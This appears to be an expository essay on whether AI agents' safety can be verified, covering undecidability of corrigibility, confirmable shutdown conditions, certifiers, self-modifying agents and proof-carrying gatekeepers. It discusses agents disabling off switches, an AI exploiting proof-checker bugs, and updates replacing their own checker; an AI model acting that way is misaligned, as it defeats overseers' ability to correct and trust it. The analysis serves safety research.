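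Nayebi applies this to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In debate, one method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Nayebi treats the set of valid transcripts as the oracle and concludes that no scalable oversight method can guarantee safety over an unlimited time. For ordinary debate, the oracle adds nothing to Proposition 4 because, as Nayebi notes, a program can already check a transcript by replaying it.

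The corollary does not rule out an overseer that has a halting oracle while the agents have none. If the Church–Turing thesis holds for physical systems, as Fox argues it does, nobody can build such an overseer.

Corollary 1 contains a mistake about which agents fall into which class. The classes come from the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts sets by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" in their definitions. At the first level, $\Sigma_1$ contains the confirmable sets, which can be defined by "there is a number *t* that passes this decidable check", and $\Pi_1$ contains their complements, whose definitions begin with "for every *t*". Higher levels alternate the two phrases more times.

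For an oracle in $\Sigma_k$, Nayebi places the violating pairs in $\Pi_{k+1}$. But the proof defines $\Psi(t)$ to mean that a violation occurs in some possible run of length *t*, and then shows that a pair is *outside* the violating set exactly when

$$\forall t\ \neg\Psi(t).$$

The violating pairs satisfy $\exists t\ \Psi(t)$, which places them in $\Sigma_{k+1}$, so the pairs that never violate corrigibility belong in $\Pi_{k+1}$. Nayebi repeats the mistake in the workshop version, published in February 2026.

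The simplest case, with no oracle and $k=0$, confirms the correction. If the violating pairs were in $\Pi_1$, a search could confirm any pair that never violates. A search can also confirm any pair that does violate, because an agent that disables its switch does so at some particular step, which a search through its possible runs will eventually reach. Alternating the two searches would then decide EVERBAD, which contradicts Proposition 4. The correction leaves the undecidability result intact but changes what an overseer can establish. A search can confirm that an agent will disable its switch, but no general method can confirm that an agent never will.

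## Which shutdown conditions can be confirmed by evidence?

Evidence can always justify stopping an agent that will disable its off switch, but it cannot always justify letting a safe agent run. Pérez-Acle proves that some other conditions are worse, because no procedure can confirm every case where the agent should shut down, and none can confirm every case where it should carry on.

### Three rules for a script

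In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant submits scripts, and a gatekeeper decides from each script's text whether it may run. The scripts are deterministic, can express any computation and have no time limit. On the company's servers, his three rules might read as follows:

- Safety: the script never deletes the backups.
- Confidentiality: the script publishes the same report whichever value a secret bit has. The bit might record whether the company is about to be sold.
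- Response: the script eventually answers every request, where the requests have the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The gatekeeper can confirm every violation of the safety rule by running the script until it deletes the backups. No procedure can confirm all the safe scripts (Pérez-Acle, Theorem 1). For the confidentiality and response rules, no procedure can confirm all the compliant scripts or all the violating ones.

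All five impossibility proofs rely on the fact that no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never halt. Each proof takes an arbitrary program *T* and input *I* and builds a script around them.

| Category that no procedure confirms | Script built from *T* and *I* | If *T* never halts | If *T* halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scripts | Simulates *T* on *I*, then deletes the backups | Deletes nothing | Deletes the backups |
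| Scripts that keep the secret | Simulates *T* on *I*, then publishes the secret bit | Publishes nothing | Leaks the bit |
| Scripts that leak the secret | If the bit is 0, publishes "0" immediately; if it is 1, simulates *T* on *I* first | Publishes "0" only if the bit is 0, which is a leak | Publishes "0" in both cases |
| Scripts that answer every request | On request *n*, simulates *T* on *I* for *n* steps, then loops forever if *T* has halted and answers if not | Answers every request | Answers only the early requests |
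| Scripts that leave a request unanswered | On any request, simulates *T* on *I*, then answers | Answers nothing | Answers every request |

In every row, the script belongs to the category in the left-hand column exactly when *T* never halts, so a procedure that confirmed the category would also confirm that *T* never halts. In the fourth row, for example, if *T* halts after 1,000 steps, the script answers requests 0 to 999 and hangs on all later ones. Testing the first 900 requests would not distinguish it from a script that always answers.

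Whether the gatekeeper can confirm leaks depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer reads the report but has no clock, so it cannot tell whether a report has ended or is only slow. If the observer could time each line, any difference between the two runs would appear at a definite step, and the gatekeeper could confirm leaks the same way it confirms deletions.

Although no procedure confirms all the safe scripts, a proof can still settle a particular one, even a hard one. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a certain function, with many consequences for prime numbers. Lagarias, in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that it is true if and only if

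$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n \quad\text{for every } n\ge 1,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$ and $H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1n$. Suppose a script tests $n=2,3,4,\ldots$ and deletes the backups if it finds a number that breaks the inequality. MacArevey (2026), in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers*, shows that the script could skip most numbers. The smallest counterexample would have to be superabundant, meaning that its divisors add up to more, relative to its size, than those of any smaller number. But that still leaves infinitely many numbers to test.

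On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, using several independent checkers. Together with Lagarias's theorem, the proof is a finite certificate that the script will never delete anything. The script that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture needs a separate certificate.

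### What a finite record can establish

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 identifies which of the conditions that depend only on a script's visible behaviour can be confirmed by evidence. In his model, visible behaviour is the sequence of forbidden operations a script performs, values it publishes and answers it returns on each input. A finite record lists the first few of these events on finitely many inputs, for example "on request 3, publishes 7 and then deletes the backups". A script matches the record if its behaviour on those inputs begins with those events.

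According to the theorem, a category of scripts is confirmable exactly when some program can list finite records such that a script belongs to the category if and only if it matches at least one of them. "Will delete the backups" meets this test because a program can list every record in which the backups are deleted.

If such a list exists, the gatekeeper can run a script on the inputs in each record, rotating among the records so that an endless run does not block the others. The gatekeeper returns "yes" as soon as the script matches a record. The harder part of the proof uses two properties of every confirmable category to show that each one has such a list.

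If a script belongs to a confirmable category, any script that visibly does everything it does and more must also belong. Suppose instead that script *a* is in the category but script *b*, which does everything *a* does and more, is not. For any program *T*, we can build a new script that copies *a* while simulating *T* in the background, then does the rest of what *b* does if *T* halts. The new script is in the category exactly when *T* never halts, so a procedure that confirmed membership would also confirm non-halting, which no procedure can do for every *T*.

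Some finite part of each member's behaviour must also be enough for membership. Suppose instead that *a* is in the category, but every script that shows only a finite part of *a*'s behaviour is outside it. We can build a script that, on input *n*, does nothing visible if *T* halts within *n* steps and otherwise copies what *a* does on *n*. If *T* halts, this script does something visible on only finitely many inputs, so it too is in the category exactly when *T* never halts.

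Given both properties, a program can produce the list. For each finite record, it builds a script that does what the record describes and nothing more, and it keeps the record if the procedure confirms the script.

"Never deletes the backups" fails the requirement that a condition stay true when the script does more, because a script that hasn't deleted them yet may do so later. "Leaks the secret" fails the same requirement. A script that publishes "1" only when the secret bit is 0 leaks the bit, but if it also publishes "1" when the bit is 1, its output no longer reveals the bit. "Answers every request" fails the requirement that a finite part of the script's behavior be enough to confirm the condition, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

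A script that runs forever and never does anything visible gives designers a quick test. If a condition on visible behaviour separates some scripts from others, the side that contains this silent script is not confirmable. Every script does at least as much as the silent one, so if its side were confirmable, every script would be on that side. The silent script obeys "never delete the backups", so no procedure confirms all the scripts that obey that rule. It violates "answer every request", so no procedure confirms all the scripts that violate that rule. Rice's theorem can show that a condition is undecidable, but not which side lacks a procedure. Like that theorem, the test does not apply to conditions on a script's text.

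### Common shutdown conditions on the arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy also shows how far a condition is from being decidable. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) uses it to classify questions about programs that toss coins. If $C$ is a decidable check, the confirmable conditions on a program $x$ have the form $\exists t\,C(x,t)$ and make up the class $\Sigma_1$. Their negations have the form $\forall t\,C(x,t)$ and make up $\Pi_1$. The decidable conditions are exactly those in both classes. One level up, conditions in $\Sigma_2$ have the form $\exists s\,\forall t\,C(x,s,t)$, and those in $\Pi_2$ have the form $\forall s\,\exists t\,C(x,s,t)$. A condition is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other condition in the class reduces to it. Rewording a complete condition without changing its meaning cannot move it to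 a lower level.

In the table, "refute" means to confirm that the condition is false. Each condition is complete for the class shown.

| Condition on the assistant | Class | Can a procedure confirm it? | Can a procedure refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will ever delete the backups | $\Sigma_1$ | Yes | No |
| Will delete them with probability above $q$ (for $0\le q<1$) | $\Sigma_1$ | Yes | No |
| Will delete them with probability below $q$ (for $0<q\le 1$) | $\Sigma_2$ | No | No |
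| Will eventually answer every request | $\Pi_2$ | No | No |
| Will publish the same report whatever the secret | $\Pi_2$ | No | No |

The rows about probability matter because an agent's policy can choose actions at random, so the company may want to limit a risk instead of forbidding an event. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant ever deletes the backups, and let $p_t$ be the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. If the only source of chance is at most one fair coin toss per step, a program can compute $p_t$. It runs the assistant for $t$ steps on each of the $2^t$ possible sequences of tosses and counts the share that lead to a deletion. Allowing more steps can only add deletions, so

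$$p_1\le p_2\le p_3\le\cdots,\qquad p=\lim_{t\to\infty}p_t .$$

If the limit is above $q$, some term must already be above $q$. Conversely, if some term is above $q$, so is the limit. Hence

$$p>q\iff\exists t\ \ p_t>q,$$

which is a $\Sigma_1$ condition. The gatekeeper computes $p_1,p_2,p_3,\ldots$ and raises the alarm at the first value above $q$. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin at every step and deletes the backups the first time it gets heads. The values are then $\tfrac12,\tfrac34,\tfrac78,\ldots$, and with $q=0.8$ the alarm comes at the third step.

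The condition is still undecidable. A script could delete the backups if a fair coin lands heads, and otherwise simulate *T* on *I* and then delete them. The probability of deletion is 1 if *T* halts on *I* and exactly ½ if it does not, so a program that could decide whether the probability is above ½ could also decide whether *T* halts on *I*. Kaminski and Katoen use this construction to prove completeness for the expected output of a randomized program, which includes probabilities as a special case. The set EVERBAD, which Nayebi proved undecidable, corresponds to $q=0$, with a violation of corrigibility in place of a deletion.

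"Below $q$" is harder than "above $q$" because the values may approach $q$ without reaching it. In the coin example, every $p_t$ is below 1 but the limit is exactly 1, so no finite stretch of the sequence shows that the probability is not below 1. To establish that the probability is below $q$, one needs a margin $\delta$ that lasts forever:

$$p<q\iff\exists\delta>0\ \forall t\ \ p_t<q-\delta .$$

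Whether evidence can refute a false risk limit therefore depends on how the limit is worded. "At most $q$" is the negation of "above $q$", so the gatekeeper can refute it whenever it is false. "Strictly below $q$" is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, and no procedure can confirm it whenever it is true or refute it whenever it is false.

The response rule has the form $\forall n\,\exists t$, so it is in $\Pi_2$. It is also $\Pi_2$-complete, because any condition of the form "for every $n$ there is an $m$ that passes this check" gives a script that, on request $n$, searches for such an $m$ and answers when it finds one. This script answers every request if and only if the condition is true. Pérez-Acle then reduces response to confidentiality. Given any script, he builds another that publishes zeros forever if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it publishes one zero each time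 the given script answers the next request. The reports for the two bit values are identical if and only if the given script answers every request.

For a deterministic assistant, one can confirm "will answer request 7" by waiting for the answer. For a randomised assistant, Kaminski and Katoen prove that "will answer request 7 with probability 1" is $\Pi_2$-complete, which makes it as hard to decide as whether a deterministic assistant will answer every request. The assistant could use coin tosses to pick a whole number $i$, with every whole number having a positive probability, and run a given program on $i$ before answering. It then answers with probability 1 exactly when the program halts on every $i$.

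Conditions at higher levels require stronger oracles. The imaginary halting oracle from the discussion of overseers could decide whether a script will ever delete the backups. Pérez-Acle shows that it could not decide the confidentiality or response rules, which would require a second oracle that decides whether programs using the first one halt.

### A safe script that the certifier misses

Since no procedure confirms every safe script, the gatekeeper might accept one that confirms many. Suppose it uses a certifier *A*, a program that reads a script and a proposed certificate and always finishes with "valid" or "not valid". *A* is sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for a script that deletes the backups. Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10 states that if *A* is $n$ bits long, it misses some safe script of about $n$ bits. The script, which we can call $s_A$, contains a copy of *A*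 and does the following:

1. It obtains its own text, using the technique behind quines.
2. It goes through all possible certificates in order and runs *A* on each, to check whether it certifies that $s_A$ is safe.
3. If *A* accepts one, $s_A$ deletes the backups.

If *A* accepted a certificate, $s_A$ would delete the backups, and *A* would have certified an unsafe script. We assume that *A* is sound, so this cannot happen. The search therefore never ends, and $s_A$ is safe because it never deletes anything, but *A* never certifies it. By contrast, the model *M′*, which contradicts its verifier, may misbehave.

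The script consists of a copy of *A* and a wrapper whose length does not depend on *A*. Pérez-Acle built such scripts for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. The wrapper added 938 to 949 characters, so "about $n$ bits" is accurate only for much longer certifiers. No certifier accepted the script written against it, and no script performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

Adding $s_A$ to the approved scripts by hand produces a new certifier, which misses another safe script. Every certifier misses infinitely many safe scripts. If one missed only finitely many, adding them all would produce a certifier that confirmed every safe script.

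Logicians have studied a version of $s_A$ in which the certifier is a system of mathematical axioms. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a Turing machine that halts if it finds a proof that it does not halt. Explicit examples usually search for a contradiction instead. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, in October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov found a 215-state machine that searches all proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that. An earlier machine, built by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson in 2016, had 7,910 states and was based on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of a search for contradictions in ZF. If ZF is consistent, a script that simulates Reshetnikov's machine and then deletes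 the backups would be safe, but a gatekeeper that accepted only proofs in ZF would never approve it.

A company that trusts proofs in ZF already believes that ZF is consistent, so it could add that belief as an axiom and approve the script. However, the new certifier could not approve a machine that searched for contradictions in the enlarged system.

### Rewriting a condition so that evidence can confirm it

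Pérez-Acle recommends that people who write such conditions make compliance depend on something the script visibly does, rather than on something it never does or always eventually does. A designer who wants "never writes harmfully to the database" could instead require the script to obtain a signed approval before its first write. A finite record showing a valid signature and no earlier write establishes compliance, and nothing the script does later can change that.

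The approval rule can be confirmed by evidence if it requires that the script actually obtain approval before writing, on requests the designer has named in advance. The silent script complies with the similar rule "never writes without approval", so no procedure can confirm every script that complies with that rule. "Obtains approval before writing, on every request" can't be confirmed either, because no finite record covers every request.

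The rewritten condition gives up much of what the designer wanted. A script that only reads the database fails it, because the script never asks for approval. The condition also covers only the first write, so a script could then delete the backups and still satisfy it. The designer can require ten approved writes, with a separate signature before each, but not a signature before every write the script will ever make. A signature also does not show that a write is harmless, so the signer still has to judge that.

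The other two rules have confirmable versions with similar drawbacks. "Answers each of these fifty test requests" is confirmable, but it allows the script to hang on the fifty-first. "Finishes, with the same report for both values of the secret" is also confirmable, because a finished report cannot change, but it excludes every script that publishes a continuous log, even if the log reveals nothing about the secret.

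Even with the confirmable version, the classifier may run forever if an approval never comes. The designer can avoid this by scoring the history instead of the script, and rewarding a write only if a valid signature already appears in the record. That reward function is computable, but it gives the assistant no reward for harmless writes that nobody has approved.

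## Does the undecidability result apply to the agents people build?

Engineers regularly prove that particular programs are safe, and undecidability theorems don't prevent this. Yet when the journal version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared in 2021, many writers of popular summaries took it to show that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, accepted the theorem but denied that it rules out safe AI, arguing that people build particular programs, not arbitrary ones.

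### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

CSER compares predicting programs to proving mathematical statements. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict the behavior of every program, but anyone can predict the behavior of one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and engineers have verified an operating system. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

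The objection is correct, and the definition of "decidable" makes it stronger. For any single script, either a program that always prints "will delete the backups" or one that always prints "will not" gives the correct answer, so the question is decidable for that script even if nobody knows which program is correct. The same holds for 500 scripts, because a program can store the 500 correct answers in a table. Undecidability arises only with infinitely many scripts. A company with 500 scripts may still not know the answers, and the theorem does not settle whether it can find them.

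Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but say it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable if such machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

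Whether the result applies depends on whether the agent will run any program it receives. Being written in a general-purpose language is not enough, since a ten-line clean-up script may be written in one too. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, but the server assistant is useful largely because it runs whatever script a job requires. The assumption therefore fits ordinary coding agents better than CSER's reply suggests.

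However, the proof also requires that the script can do harm. If the assistant runs scripts only on a machine with no connection to the backups, the owner knows that none of them will delete the backups, whatever else they do. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that runs arbitrary programs with enough access to do harm.

Some evidence supports CSER's view that hard cases are rare. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small machine language. For 98.2% of them, methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence could decide whether the program met the safety rule, and they made no mistakes. These programs are much shorter than anything an engineer would write, so the percentage does not carry over to real scripts. An attacker could also write one of the rare hard scripts on purpose, so the theorem matters less to a company that runs only its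 own engineers' scripts than to one that accepts scripts from strangers.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He focuses on a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself because a solution to this hardest case would also cover the easier ones, and because he expects advancing technology to force people to face it eventually. This reply to CSER amounts to a forecast that developers will not keep to designs they can verify. The forecast may well be right, since coding agents already write and run their own scripts, but computability theory cannot establish it because it concerns people's choices. An impossibility result for the hardest case does not settle the easier cases, which Yampolskiy leaves for future work. He argues that partial safety is not enough when the risk is existential, which is a reason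 to avoid unverifiable designs but does not show that verifiable ones are impossible.

### Two scripts that search for counterexamples

The script that deletes the backups if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is an example of a particular program that we can't certify. The conjecture was still open in early December 2026, when *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used it as a test case.

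Pérez-Acle ran such a program for up to a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and never performed the forbidden operation. He also ran a control program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. The test can therefore detect a violation, but only within the steps it runs. Nobody can currently certify the Goldbach script because mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is true. A proof would settle the matter, and the halting problem does not rule one out.

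The script that searches for a counterexample to Lagarias's inequality was in the same position until Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis made a certificate possible, even though no general method exists. The script was already safe before the proof.

A complete certificate for this script has to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, that Lagarias's inequality follows from it, and that the script tests the inequality correctly. The inequality contains logarithms, so a computer has to round, and a rounding error could make some number appear to break the inequality. The script would then delete the backups even though the hypothesis is true. A programmer can prevent this by keeping track of the possible error and calculating more digits until the error is too small to change which side is larger. This always works eventually, because the two sides are equal only at $n=1$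 and the script starts at 2.

Nobody can read 17 million lines of proof closely, so confidence in this certificate depends on the programs that checked it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small program that must accept every Lean proof. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. He wrote a new, formally verified checker called con-leche. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Both accepted Alpöge's proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original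 files could not interfere.

Even a perfect proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. Karazoupis wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean and proved it, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof. The conjecture requires two primes that add up to the target, but his version requires only that their sum minus the target be zero. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. An audit of 999,998 targets found that this solution was correct only for 6.

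A company that accepts scripts with proofs attached should therefore itself write the statement "this script never deletes the backups", rather than leave the wording to whoever submits the script. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used the statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

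### Agents made from verified parts

Melo and colleagues recommend designing safety into an agent from the start instead of trying to verify a finished one. They begin with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any agent built by applying these operations to these models also has the property, and there are infinitely many such agents. Their main example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts.

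Halting carries over easily from the parts to the whole, but many other properties do not. Suppose one script moves old backups into a temporary folder, and another empties that folder. Neither deletes the backups when it runs alone on a normal server, but running them in that order does. Two scripts that each spend $300 can together break a $500 spending cap. To build safely from parts, an engineer has to prove that each part is safe when started from any state the other parts might leave the server in, or choose a property that does carry over.

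Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that works for any model that always halts. The judge function checks the model's output. If the output passes, the system returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the system returns a substitute that is known to pass. The combined system never returns a rejected output, and nobody has to understand how the model works. The filter requires some extra computation, and the answer is less useful whenever the filter replaces the model's output.

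Suppose an image classifier should report the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network returns 1.3, the filter replaces it with 1. The server assistant outputs scripts, so the filter's substitute might be a command to shut down.

The filter can guarantee only what the judge can compute. The judge can check that a script contains no delete command and calls no other program by reading its text. But no judge can decide for every script whether it will ever delete the backups, because the halting reduction shows that problem to be undecidable. The filter moves the difficulty from the model, which may be enormous, to the choice of a judge, which can be small. This is often worthwhile, but the company must settle for a computable test that is stricter than the condition it cares about.

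A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several, such as the two scripts that together destroy the backups. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about a language model's individual outputs does not extend to an agent that calls the model in a loop.

### Does guaranteed halting make other properties decidable?

According to Melo and colleagues, ensuring that an autonomous system halts also makes its other properties decidable, including its alignment. This is true if inputs have a fixed length. There are $2^L$ possible inputs of $L$ bits, and because the model halts on every one, a program can run it on each and apply the judge to each output. With 20 bits, this takes about a million runs. A language model that reads 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible inputs of full length,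 so the question is decidable but nobody could answer it this way.

The claim fails if inputs can be of any length. Given any program *T* and input *I*, consider an agent that does the following on request number $n$:

1. It simulates *T* on *I* for $n$ steps.
2. If *T* has halted by then, the agent returns a command to delete the backups.
3. If *T* has not halted, the agent returns a command to do nothing.

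The agent always halts, because it never simulates more than $n$ steps. Suppose the judge rejects the delete command and approves the other one. The judge then approves the agent's output on every request exactly when *T* never halts on *I*. A program that decided alignment for all agents that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem.

Guaranteed halting helps somewhat, even with unlimited inputs. If an agent is misaligned, testing it on requests 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually produce an output that the judge rejects. Without the guarantee, the search could get stuck on a request that the agent never answers. In the arithmetical hierarchy, the guarantee lowers the condition "answers every request acceptably" from $\Pi_2$ to $\Pi_1$, but there is still no procedure that can confirm the condition for every agent that meets it.

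The guarantee also has to come from the agent's design, because no program can tell whether an arbitrary agent always halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. If the designer also limits the length of each observation, the agent can receive only finitely many different inputs in its lifetime, and their claim holds. They also suggest writing the deadline into the agent's objective, with a lateness penalty larger than any reward the agent could earn.

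### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A company does not need a correct verdict on every possible script. It needs to run the scripts its business depends on and to refuse the dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle formalises this in his Theorem 4. Let $P$ be the set of scripts that obey the rule and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, such as the nightly maintenance jobs. The gatekeeper needs a list $A$ that contains every obligatory script and no forbidden one:

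$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

By the theorem, a gatekeeper that always answers can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. If the gatekeeper may leave some scripts waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. This follows because the gatekeeper is a program that decides or confirms the set of scripts it admits, and any program that decides or confirms a suitable set can serve as the gatekeeper.

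Suppose the maintenance jobs only read files, copy them and restart services. The list can then consist of all scripts that use only those three kinds of command and cannot overwrite the backups. A program can check both conditions from a script's text. If the company insisted on running every safe script, $O$ would equal $P$, and no suitable list would exist.

A designer can write such a list into a reward function. The assistant receives a reward for running a script on the list and for shutting down if the job requires any other. This reward is computable and never encourages the assistant to run a script that deletes the backups. Its only errors are rewarding shutdown when the job requires a harmless script that is not on the list.

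Some computer systems already work this way. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs called eBPF extensions into its kernel, where a faulty program could crash the whole machine. Before an extension can run, a verifier must prove it safe, so some harmless extensions are rejected. With proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must attach a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof. Such a gatekeeper could have admitted the Riemann script only after November 2026 and would still have to refuse the Goldbach script.

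How many acceptable models a list excludes depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle tested very simple lists on every possible model with three, four or five states, including more than five million with five states. For the safety rule, the list admitted only models that do not contain the forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, because a model can contain the operation in a state it never reaches, and larger models can have more such states. For the confidentiality rule, a list that admitted only models that publish nothing covered 35.3% of the acceptable models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Every model could be checked exactly because the models are finite, so the lists excluded acceptable models because they were crude, not because of undecidability.

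Better lists require more proofs. Engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel, matches its specification. AI can now write very long formal proofs too, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Breitner describes as AI-written. That proof is about mathematics, so it does not show how cheaply AI could verify a company's scripts.

The seL4 proof supports CSER's position because it is about a particular piece of software. It also shows that verification has wider uses than train scheduling, the example Alfonseca and colleagues give. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, so a kernel can match its specification perfectly and still run a script that deletes the backups.

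### Agents that change themselves

A proof about one version of an agent may not cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable function $\Phi$ that turns the text of one version into the text of its successor. His Theorem 7 states that, under certain conditions, no program can decide for every version whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe.

The undecidability result assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, that a program which never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe version has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, whether a version and its successor are both safe or both unsafe depends only on the version's behaviour. The program that never answers matches its successor in this way and the safe version with an unsafe successor does not, so the property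 is non-trivial and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two further conclusions that do not follow. One is that no program can decide whether the successor to a version known to be safe will also be safe. His example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means "answers every input", and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so a program that always returns "no" correctly decides whether the successor is safe.

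His other conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified for the future, has a counterexample. Suppose again that "safe" means "answers every input", and that each update adds 1 to every answer. The exception is a system that answers 0 to input 0, whose next version never answers anything. This update rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. A system that starts by answering 1 to every input will next answer 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every update, but a simple induction proves that it always stays safe.

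Some update rules make the safety of the next version undecidable, even when the current version is known to be safe. Suppose the current version only prints the text of a program *T* and an input *I*, which is harmless for any *T* and *I*. Its successor simulates *T* on *I* and then deletes the backups, so it deletes them exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

A better rule is for the company to install a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that this version never deletes the backups, and to keep the old version otherwise. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too, however much the assistant changes. The company will have to reject some safe updates because they lack a proof. It also has to protect the checker from the updates. If an update could replace the checker, the company would need a proof that the new checker is sound, and Gödel's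 incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent proof system that includes arithmetic from proving its own consistency. The same rule covers an assistant that writes new programs instead of changing its own code, since the checker can vet each one before it runs.

Gumbau Mezquita doubts that supervision of this kind can work for an artificial general intelligence. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, while an equally general supervisor needs a supervisor of its own. This is a serious problem for a supervisor that must reach its own verdict on any system it is given, but a proof checker only has to verify a proof supplied to it. The checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, for example, could not have found it. A small program can therefore approve the work of a much more capable one if the more capable one has to supply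 the proof.

### Finite systems of every size

Real computers are finite, and Melo and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an agent that always halts can be checked. In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita objected that finiteness does not help if the guarantee has to cover finite systems of every size. His argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a language for stating how some or all objects in a system are related. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can confirm every first-order sentence that is true in all finite systems.

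The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program *T*, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of *T* running until it halts, laid out as a grid with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape. The sentence requires the first row to show the starting position, each later row to follow from the previous one by *T*'s rules, and some row to show *T* in a halting state. A finite grid fits this description exactly when *T* halts. For example, if *T* halts after 1,000 steps, the grid has about 1,000 rows. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite systems exactly when *T* never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every *T* that never halts.

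A program can in principle check whether a rule holds on a cluster of three of the company's servers, or any other fixed number, by going through all the possible states. But no program can determine, for every rule, whether it holds on clusters of every size. The agent that simulates *T* for $n$ steps on request $n$ is a counterexample to Melo and colleagues' claim for a similar reason, because each request is easy to check but there is no largest request.

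The objection is sound, but it matters only to a company that needs a single guarantee for every cluster size. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-modifying system needs such a guarantee, because nobody knows which finite configuration it will produce next. The company could avoid the problem by capping the cluster at 1,000 machines, which leaves finitely many cases, or by requiring a new proof before each expansion. With a suitable design, one proof can cover every size. If each server keeps its copy of the backups until it receives a signed approval to delete it, whatever the other servers do, a proof about one server holds for a cluster of any size.

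## Does a time limit make the question answerable?

A company can find out whether a script will delete the backups within a million steps by running a copy of it for a million steps in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The run always ends, so the question is decidable. The same method works for any condition that covers a fixed number of steps and inputs. However, the running time can be enormous, and a condition with a time limit may not be the one the designer cares about.

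Pérez-Acle defines limited versions of his three rules for scripts. The limited safety rule requires only that the script does not delete the backups in its first $T$ steps, which takes one run to check. Checking the limited confidentiality rule means comparing what the script has published by step $T$ for each value of the secret bit, which takes two runs. The response rule also needs a limit on the number of requests, because it would otherwise cover infinitely many. Checking that the script answers each of $N$ requests within $T$ steps takes $N$ runs.

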